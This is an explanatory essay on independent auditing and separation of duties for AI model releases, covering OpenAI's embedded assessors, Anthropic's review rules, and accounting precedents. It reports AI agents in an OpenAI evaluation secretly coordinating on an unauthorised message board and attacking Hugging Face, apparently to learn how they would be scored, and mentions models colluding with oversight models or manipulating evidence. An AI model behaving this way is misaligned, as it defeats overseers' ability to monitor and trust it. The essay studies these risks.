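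The economists ran a two-year trial with 473 plants, leaving about half under the usual system and changing four things for the rest. They assigned auditors to plants at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff repeated the auditors' measurements at a random selection of plants, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

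Under the usual system, auditors greatly underreported pollution. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants they audited also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. This drop was modest compared with the normal variation between plants, but it was concentrated among the worst polluters, where it did the most good.

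The economists tested the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from central payment. Back-checks alone might have helped a good deal, because an auditor who expects someone to repeat a measurement has a reason to get it right. Random assignment may matter as much as the source of the money. If a company can't choose its auditor, the auditor has no future contract to protect. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, which suggests that the rules made the difference, rather than the auditors' character.

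Two differences call for caution in applying this to AI. First, a smokestack reading is a number with a legal limit, and a second engineer can easily repeat it. Many release conditions have no number, and repeating a dangerous-capability evaluation takes specialists and access to the model. Second, Gujarat's regulator could punish the plants, whereas an auditor of a voluntary safety framework reports mainly to the public and the company. Olken's road-building experiment showed that people steal less when they expect an audit, and the Gujarat trial showed that auditors must also be able to report a failure without losing business.

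### External review under Anthropic's policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy addresses some of these conflicts in its rules for external reviewers. Anthropic selects reviewers in consultation with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't hold a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't have family, romantic or household ties to anyone who works there. Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose income and reputation "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies.

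Because of the word "entirely", a reviewer that earned 80% of its income from AI developers would pass that test, although it might hesitate to offend them. The policy doesn't specify who pays the reviewer, and Anthropic still chooses the reviewer, as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors.

Reviewers get more access to the Risk Report. Their version has only the cuts that Anthropic needs to comply with legal prohibitions or protect its legal rights. Their public comments cover the reasoning, any disagreements and whether the cuts in the public version are justified. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

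This is a review of an argument. It can show that Anthropic's case for low risk is weak. To confirm that staff ran the required tests on the model that customers received, the reviewer would also need to see the records behind the report. The separate annual review of procedural commitments is much closer to a compliance audit, but Anthropic commissions that review too, and version 3.0 doesn't apply the conflict-of-interest rules to it or commit Anthropic to publishing the result.

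### The promise of embedded assessors

An embedded assessor works inside the developer for weeks or months and sees material that outsiders can't. The case for this arrangement grew stronger after the summer's security incidents. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders usually examined only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack had arisen much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by questioning a model.

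Short deadlines also limit outside testing. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with Astra before its release. SecureBio said it got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such work, independent evaluators often need at least twenty. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

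In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with the access of an employee, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic moved first, announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in mid-September. NPR reports that Accenture's evaluators will have employee-like access. But Accenture's business with Anthropic also includes promoting Anthropic's AI tools to corporate customers. Neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest, and Anthropic didn't answer NPR's request for comment.

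Accenture could separate the two teams, as large accounting firms try to do, and do honest work. Accenture would still be an odd choice under Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports, if those rules applied. They bar reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic, and a firm that earns money from the spread of Anthropic's products arguably has one.

### OpenAI's four agreements

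On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement several AI companies signed in September.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most extensive of the four arrangements. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert the company's attempts to align or control them or their successors. They will examine whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether someone could detect it by reading a model's reasoning.

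METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

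Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week engagement starting in early December. Its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, along with selected evaluations, safety case documents and many transcripts. OpenAI pays for computing and equipment, but Transluce takes no fee.

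The published terms restrict the work in several ways:

- **Scope.** UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides.
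- **People.** OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation.
- **Internal messages.** None of the four has access to the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. She was speaking in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).
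- **Attestation.** Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.
- **Publication.** OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. Both Apollo and Transluce can explain how the redactions affected their work. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

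Some of these terms are reasonable. Any auditor should check an employee's remark before publishing it, and the attestation rule leaves Apollo free to do so. But OpenAI holds most of the records that could confirm the remark. Suppose an OpenAI engineer told Apollo that the company had swapped the tested build for another, as Fernhill's engineer could have told the auditor. If the relevant logs were outside the agreed scope and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could report only that it had asked for an attestation and not received one.

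Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes about access to the committee. If OpenAI refused a request for plainly relevant records, directors would hear about it, and readers of the list would have some reason to be suspicious. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do.

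### Is this "employee-level" access?

Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts the terms with a proposal METR published in October. METR wanted assessors to have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would normally have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's engagement was narrower than this proposal.

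OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". The access may be deeper than any outside evaluator had at OpenAI before and still fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September, since few employees work without the company's messaging system or a free choice of whom to talk to.

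In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as a voluntary step with credible partners but thought they broke the pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

By early December, Alex Meinke of Apollo, one of the assessors, had publicly accused OpenAI of not giving the access it had committed to, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Meinke said the company now treated one part of a model's training as the assessment's whole scope. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence ongoing talks. He said assessors had the company's largest training run, its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask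 for more.

Neither side named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. But if Apollo sees mainly training data, it can say little about whether models misbehave when OpenAI's staff use them, which is one of its four questions. Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Such a report would embarrass OpenAI, but it would be honest. The greater danger is that an assessor will rely on the company's assurances where evidence is missing and not disclose it.

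### Which engagements test a release condition?

Most of this work measures models or safeguards. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments in OpenAI's programme checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

| Engagement | What it examines | Does it test compliance with a release condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: external review of a Risk Report | Whether the report's reasoning and redactions are sound | No |
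| Anthropic: annual procedural review | Whether the company followed its main procedural commitments | Yes, for procedure only |
| Anthropic: Accenture's embedded evaluators | Employee-like access reported, but not a detailed scope | Unclear |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | No; it tests models and safeguards |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run; later, perhaps, monitoring | No; it tests a model and possibly a safeguard |
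| OpenAI: Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment evaluations | No; it tests the company's tests |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The internal workings of models in training | No; it mainly supports OpenAI's researchers |

The findings could still serve as evidence in a compliance audit. If Transluce found that an evaluation missed common forms of deception, an auditor could ask whether a release that relied on that evaluation had "sufficiently minimized" the risk. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a follow-on assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover how evaluation results inform release decisions, which would come closer to testing a release condition than anything in the first phase. An assessor could, for example, compare the date of a result with the date of the decision that was supposed to depend on it.

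The companies understandably began with the models, because the incidents of 2026 involved agents escaping controls during testing, and a signed approval form would not have stopped them. OpenAI has also tried to shape what assessors look for, whereas financial auditors don't get their criteria from the client. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for OpenAI to fix problems before publication.

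### METR's investigation after the Hugging Face attack

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI gave a different kind of access to three outsiders, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research. Mother Jones reports that they initially had two days on site, and that OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

METR takes no payment from AI companies for such work, but it has disclosed other ties to them, both to NPR's readers and to its own. It gets free use of the companies' products and works with their unreleased models. METR says these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with other company employees. A specialist organisation would find it hard to avoid all such ties in a field this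 small. Refusing a fee removes one reason to be lenient, but METR still depends on companies to invite it back.

METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the evaluation would score them. An outsider testing the released model through an API would have had almost no chance of discovering any of this.

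The finding about motive is weaker than the finding about messages because the investigators had limited access and relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood called these analysis agents' output "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". People can check a message count against the logs, but they have to interpret a large sample of conversations to judge what the agents under investigation were trying to do.

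The investigation also began because Hugging Face noticed the attack and reported it, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to let outsiders in. A release that breaks a rule without causing harm creates no such pressure, so it doesn't lead to an outside investigation.

### Three dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Mowshowitz describes all three as closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators.

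According to Mowshowitz, the company's stated reason was that the three had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether that was justified. The three researchers have focused on what happened to the promise of embedded assessors. Mikita Balesni recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked his colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already committed to employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

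Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the three shared, with whom and under what instructions. A company with valuable secrets has to be able to punish leaks, including leaks to people with good intentions. The former employees also have a personal reason to think badly of OpenAI. But their criticism of the assessors' terms doesn't depend on who was right about the dismissals, because Transluce and Apollo have published much the same terms.

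The dismissals could make future audits harder, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Von Arx told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. OpenAI's engineers now know that three colleagues who dealt with outside investigators lost their jobs over what they shared, so a cautious engineer might answer only the question asked or refer the assessor to the official contact.

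Clear written permission would help more than general encouragement. The company and the auditor could agree in advance which subjects any employee may discuss, and promise that nobody will be punished for discussing them. Anthropic's policy protects staff who report possible breaches from retaliation, and it rules out non-disparagement agreements that would discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. But neither promise plainly covers an employee who shows an outside reviewer a confidential document, which is when staff most need to know whether they are protected.

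### Enough auditors, and the money to pay them

Even a developer that wanted an AAL-2 audit of every major release might struggle to find an auditor. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI systems. Few of them have experience of checking whether a company followed its own rules. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, pointed out that people with the necessary expertise have usually come into contact with the developers during their careers. Strict rules on independence would therefore further reduce the small number of available auditors.

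METR is among the best-known of these organisations, but its budget is small compared with those of the companies it studies. In October 2024 it announced about $17 million in donations through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. That would have paid for about 17 AAL-2 audits at $1 million each, with none of it left for the research on measuring AI abilities that METR is known for.

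The same sums are trivial for developers. A $1 million audit would cost the hypothetical developer described earlier less than a three-hour delay would. The obstacle is getting developers' money to auditors without letting developers control who does the work or what it finds. A central pool solved this for a few hundred plants in Gujarat. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and an independent body could use it to assign auditors and repeat some of their checks. Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees company auditors. This nonprofit could take on much of the role.

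Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because there are few auditors and they specialise in different things. An organisation that studies models' internal workings can't readily replace one that knows how to trace an approval through a company's records. The body might have to choose from two or three suitable candidates, or put together a team from several organisations. Even then, the developer would not choose its own auditor, and an auditor could report a deviation without risking its next contract.

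## How does separation of duties stop one team from releasing a model alone?

Separation of duties works before a release, while an audit usually comes afterwards. A team that wants to skip a step has to persuade someone else to help, or leave a gap in the records that someone else is likely to see. Separation also catches honest mistakes, because a second person looks at the work.

### Where the principle comes from

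Accountants divide a transaction into four parts: authorising it, carrying it out, holding the asset and recording what happened. Suppose an office buys a laptop. A manager approves the purchase, a buyer places the order, a storekeeper takes delivery and a bookkeeper enters the invoice. If the buyer orders a second laptop to take home, the bookkeeper will have an invoice that matches no approval. Someone who did all four jobs could invent the approval and record the laptop as office supplies. In *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2014), the US Government Accountability Office similarly tells federal managers that no individual should control all the key parts of a transaction.

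Computers made separation of duties harder, because a single program can carry out every step. David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, adapted it for software in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military security at the time focused mostly on keeping secrets, while businesses worried more about false entries. In the Clark–Wilson model, users can change important data only through approved programs, and the system holds a list of which user may run which program on which data. Someone has to certify that this list doesn't give one person incompatible jobs.

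The person who certifies a program can't also run it on real data. Otherwise a programmer could write a payment program with a hidden flaw, approve it and then exploit the flaw. Applied to a model release, this rule would mean the engineer who writes the release script couldn't run it on the live service.

The American standards agency NIST includes separation of duties as control AC-5 in its catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), also known as SP 800-53. The control requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to set people's access permissions to match. NIST's guidance adds that staff who administer access controls should not also administer the audit functions. But each organisation draws up its own list of duties, so a company could meet the wording of AC-5 with a list that omits the most important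 pair of duties to separate.

### Seven duties in a model release

A model release has no cash or storeroom, but it has similar jobs. The table lists seven and the combinations to avoid.

| Duty | What the holder does | Keep apart from | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Trains the model and makes later changes | Evaluate, approve, deploy | Builders choose tests their model will pass, or serve a copy that nobody tested |
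| Evaluate | Tests the model and its safeguards | Build, own the safeguards, approve | Evaluators grade their own filters, or accept their own weak evidence |
| Own the safeguards | Designs and maintains filters and access limits | Evaluate, approve | The owners declare their own work sufficient |
| Approve | Decides whether the conditions are met, or grants a waiver | Build, evaluate, own the safeguards, deploy | The approver releases the model first and writes the approval afterwards |
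| Hold the power to deploy | Controls the systems that open a model to users | Build, approve, monitor | The holder serves an unapproved version and deletes the trace |
| Monitor | Watches the model in use and keeps the serving records | Deploy | An awkward release never appears in the records |
| Audit | Checks whether the others followed the rule | All six other duties | The auditor reports on their own work |

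Seven duties make 21 possible pairs, and the table rules out 14 of them. The other seven pairs carry less risk. For example, the engineers who build a model can usually build its filters too, as long as someone else tests both.

At Fernhill, the imaginary developer, engineers could replace the tested build with r8 without anyone else's agreement because they could both build and deploy models. If a separate operations team had controlled the public service, the engineers would have had to ask it to serve r8, and the team could have asked for an approval that covered that build. The team might still have accepted the committee's minutes, which approved "Plover 3" without a build number. Separating the duties helps only if the approval identifies the exact build, so that the second team can compare it with the one it is asked to serve.

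OpenAI and Anthropic already apply the principle to computer security. For models at the High level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework limits access to systems and data in line with separation of duties, and more than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure. In 2024 Anthropic described plans it called non-binding to require authorisation from several people for any access to a model's weights. Their rules for deciding on a release differ much more.

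### Advising, approving, delaying and reversing

A body that can only advise depends on the decision-maker to listen. If its approval is required, the release can't properly go ahead without it. A body with the power to delay can hold a release back while someone investigates, and one with the power to reverse can undo a decision already made. Companies tend to describe all four powers as "oversight", so it helps to ask which of them each body has.

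OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group mainly advises. Leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the final decision. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, because under the framework the group can't "filibuster". However, the group itself decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

Leadership appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. A member who objected to a popular launch would therefore depend on the people who wanted it for reappointment. OpenAI also makes the group responsible for overseeing adherence to the framework, so the group helps check a process it takes part in. This is a poor arrangement by the table's standard, though an outside auditor could correct for it.

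The board has stronger powers. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, written ahead of the Paris summit of February 2025, gives its Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The framework that followed in April doesn't repeat this. It lets the committee review decisions and demand reports, and lets the board reverse a decision or order a different course. The board's power dates from the first framework, which MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reported would give directors a veto. In September 2024, Altman, the chief executive, left the committee, which he had joined when OpenAI set it up in May. That was a real improvement, because he had been sitting on the body that oversaw his own decisions.

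But directors can't reverse a decision they don't know about. Tasha McCauley learned only informally about the Bing test in India that reportedly bypassed a joint safety board. Reversal also comes after release, so OpenAI could withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but couldn't recall one whose weights the public had already downloaded.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) states its conclusion in its title, and that conclusion is hard to dispute as an account of who can stop a release. The framework does require sufficient safeguards before a model at the High level is deployed, but nobody below the board can prevent the chief executive from finding that the safeguards are sufficient.

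Under OpenAI's original framework, staff scored each model's remaining risk after safeguards, and the company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below. The 2025 version dropped this rule and asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The old method involved repeating capability tests on the safeguarded model, and OpenAI now calls it flawed. That objection is reasonable, but the change gave the person who approves releases more discretion without giving anyone else more power to object.

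Anthropic requires both its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer to approve a release. How well the second approval works as a check depends on who the officer is. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, so he had a senior role in both building and approving models. Someone else may hold the post now, but the governance rules in Anthropic's current policy don't bar a head of research from taking it. The rules also don't explain what happens if the two approvers disagree.

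Under the policy, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can block a release only in marginal-risk cases. The trust has had its powers over outside review only since April 2026.

| Body | Advise | Approve | Delay | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenAI: chief executive or designate | Receives the advice | Yes, alone | Yes | Yes |
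| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Can review decisions | No | Yes, according to the company's 2025 update | Through the board |
| OpenAI: full board | Not its main role | Not required | By ordering a new course | Yes |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | Yes, with the chief executive | By withholding approval | Not specified |
| Anthropic: chief executive | Receives the advice | Yes, with the officer | By withholding approval | Not specified |
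| Anthropic: board | Consulted on reviewers | Marginal-risk cases only | By withholding approval in those cases | Not specified |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Consulted on policy changes | Marginal-risk cases only | By withholding approval in those cases | Not specified |

"Not specified" refers to Anthropic's policy. A company's board normally has wide authority over its executives, and the trust has influence through the directors it appoints. But these are general powers, and directors would have to decide to use them against a release that management had already approved.

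The companies also differ on who can change the rules. At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews a proposed change to the framework and leadership decides, as it does for a release. Leadership can therefore approve both a model and a weaker test for it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, but the board has to approve them after consulting the trust. This separates writing the rule from adopting it and gives directors a chance to ask why executives want the change now.

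Another Anthropic provision worth copying lets the chief executive, the officer, the board or the trust decide that the public version of a Risk Report leaves out too much. That decision triggers the outside review required for models past the automated-research threshold. Any one of them can make it alone, even though a release needs approval from two executives.

For models past the automated-research threshold, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy recommended that developers restrict the ability of staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get round internal usage rules. This was a recommendation to the whole industry, not a promise by Anthropic. Including the CEO matters because a chief executive with unrestricted access could bypass every other check in the company.

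### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

The first Preparedness Framework gave much of the evaluation work to a dedicated team, which assessed models for catastrophic risk and wrote the reports that the advisory group and leadership relied on. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) relayed a report that separate senior staff inside existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. Constantin was concerned that no single team now had a full view of the risks.

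OpenAI denied it the next day. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin added this reply to the article and acknowledged that she should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

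Neither side disputes that named leaders now handle separate subjects, but they disagree about whether those leaders still form a team. Separation of duties depends more on who can influence the evaluators' pay, workload and conclusions. Evaluators who report to the head of safety in practice have some protection from the managers who want to ship the model. They have less if they spend their days in a product or research team and report to Jain mainly on paper.

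Dividing the work by subject can also leave risks that span several subjects unassessed, a problem the reply doesn't address. For example, OpenAI's rule for GPT-5.3-Codex depended on both the model's hacking ability and its autonomy. The advisory group could consider the subjects together, but only if it receives comparable evidence on each. An auditor could compare the reports from before and after July to check whether anyone still assesses combined risks.

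### Reporting a breach from inside

If the people with formal powers all agree to break a rule, the remaining check inside the company is an employee who objects. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and credited employees with revealing 17% of them, more than auditors did. In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, the person said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed.

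At Anthropic, staff can report a suspected breach anonymously. The company promises to investigate and record its findings, and it updates the board every quarter on all reports, substantiated or not. If it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly. It "may" also tell the public, so outsiders could remain unaware of even a serious breach.

Anthropic's system for anonymous reports has improved. In May 2025, its policy named only one recipient, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approved releases. Version 3.0 of the policy added others, including a director when the report is about the officer. An update posted in March 2026 also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. That should help people like Fernhill's engineer, who may not realise there is anything to report.

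Staff also need information to recognise a breach. Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to give the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance, as before. Other staff with regular clearance still get a version with few cuts. The restriction is understandable because the company has grown and some details are sensitive. But it leaves fewer people who can compare the complete report with what they see at work, and an engineer well placed to notice a breach may not be among them.

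OpenAI's framework is less detailed. Any employee can raise a concern under a separate policy, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate possible breaches and correct the ones it confirms. Staff can also request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. The framework doesn't require the company to tell the board how many concerns employees raise. After October's dismissals, some staff may hesitate to use any channel that management controls.

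### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Companies often respond to a failure by adding another reviewer. How much this helps depends on whether the new reviewer would notice different things.

Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of faults. If two reviewers make their mistakes independently, the chance that both miss a given fault is

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

or 4%. Now suppose that half the time they share a blind spot, perhaps because they trained together or read the same summary. In those cases the second reviewer adds nothing and the pair misses 20%. In the other cases they work independently and miss 4%. Overall they miss

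(0.5 × 0.20) + (0.5 × 0.04) = 0.12

or 12%, three times as many. Further reviewers with the same blind spot barely help:

| Number of reviewers | Faults missed if independent | Faults missed if they share a blind spot half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

The second figure can't fall below 10%, however many reviewers the company adds. Two independent reviewers would do better, even if each were noticeably worse at the job. If each missed 30%, together they would miss 9%.

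People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million test cases. The programs were individually reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than independent mistakes would explain. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and different people get them wrong. Reviewers of AI models probably also make the same mistakes about abilities that nobody yet knows how to test.

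The calculation also assumes that someone acts on each warning. Suppose a single reviewer catches 80% of faults but can only advise, and leadership overrules one warning in four. The reviewer misses 20% of faults, and leadership ignores warnings about another 20% (a quarter of 80%). In this example, 40% of faults reach users, twice as many as if the reviewer could block the release.

When AI systems write and review much of the code, the second reviewer may be another copy of the model that wrote it, and copies are likely to share blind spots. Even a rival company's model may not be independent enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models could also cooperate. OpenAI's framework lists "colluding with oversight models" among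 the ways a model might undermine safeguards, and Anthropic warns that AI systems may one day produce much of the evidence in their own risk assessments and be able to manipulate it. Separation also fails when an engineer directs one agent to write a change and another to approve it, because the same person controls both steps. For changes that affect a release condition, a person who didn't direct the work should at least give the final approval, and should check some of the code directly instead of relying on an AI summary.

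### Barings and the American control reports

The collapse of Barings, a British merchant bank, is the standard example of incompatible duties. Nick Leeson ran its futures business in Singapore, where he managed both the traders and the back office that settled and recorded their trades. From 1992 he hid losses in an account numbered 88888. According to a July 1995 report by the Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision, the hidden losses grew from £23 million at the end of 1993 to £208 million a year later. They had reached £827 million by the time Barings failed in February 1995. The Dutch bank ING then bought Barings for £1.

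A separate back office would have had to match Leeson's trades to the exchange's records and ask who owned the account. Barings's internal auditors visited Singapore in the summer of 1994 and warned that Leeson could override the controls because he ran both trading and the back office. They recommended that he give up the back office, but he still controlled it when the bank collapsed. Most of the losses came after the warning, so the bank might well have survived if managers had acted on it promptly.

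Combined duties were only one cause of Barings' collapse. Head office in London also kept sending Singapore large sums without establishing what they were for. Barings is famous because it failed, and one failure can't show how many firms let one person run both trading and settlement without harm.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, has produced evidence from a larger group of companies. Section 404 requires the managers of public companies to assess their financial controls every year, and the outside auditors of larger companies to give their own opinion of those controls. A company must disclose any "material weakness", a flaw serious enough that a significant error in its accounts could go unnoticed.

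Ge and McVay (2005), in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, studied 261 companies that disclosed at least one such weakness. Poor separation of duties was a common one. The companies tended to be smaller, less profitable and more complex than others, and many had put too few resources into accounting. Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007) found in *Accruals Quality and Internal Control over Financial Reporting* that companies with weaknesses made less reliable estimates of money earned or owed. The link held for company-wide weaknesses but not for those confined to particular accounts. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, linked reported weaknesses to a higher chance that fraud would later emerge.

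These are correlations. A struggling company may have both poor controls and unreliable accounts because it can't afford good staff, and separating duties wouldn't necessarily fix its accounts. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation on Accrual Quality* (Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2008) got closer to cause and effect, finding that estimates improved at companies that repaired their weaknesses relative to those that didn't. But a company that repairs its controls may also be replacing its finance chief. None of these studies isolates separation of duties from other controls.

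*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) makes a better comparison. Companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million could delay compliance, so similar companies on either side of that threshold faced different rules. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but compliance was expensive and reduced the market value of small firms. This is reasonable evidence that the law changed conduct, but it tells us little about any one control because it covers the combined effect of assessment and audit.

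Companies' disclosures about their internal controls are unreliable. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) found that, among companies that later corrected their accounts because of control weaknesses, only a minority had reported those weaknesses while the accounts were wrong. If companies with a legal duty to report and an outside auditor miss or conceal so many weaknesses, an AI developer's own statement that its duties are properly separated deserves little weight.

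### How separation fails

Clark and Wilson accepted that their scheme fails if the people meant to check each other collude. They suggested choosing people at random for sensitive jobs, so that conspirators couldn't count on working together. In an AI company, collusion may happen without a secret plan, because builders, evaluators and approvers may all own shares and believe that losing to a competitor would be worse for the world. OpenAI's one-year terms and rotating chair could bring in new people, but leadership picks them, which gives up most of the benefit of rotation. Drawing two reviewers at random from a qualified pool would be better.

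A shared superior can defeat separation of duties even if nobody conspires. At both companies, the people who build models and the people who test them eventually answer to the same chief executive. NASA's internal safety staff had a similar problem before the Challenger accident. A developer can't remove every common boss without hiring outsiders. But it can have the board committee decide the pay and dismissal of the head of evaluation, and let that person speak to directors without the chief executive present.

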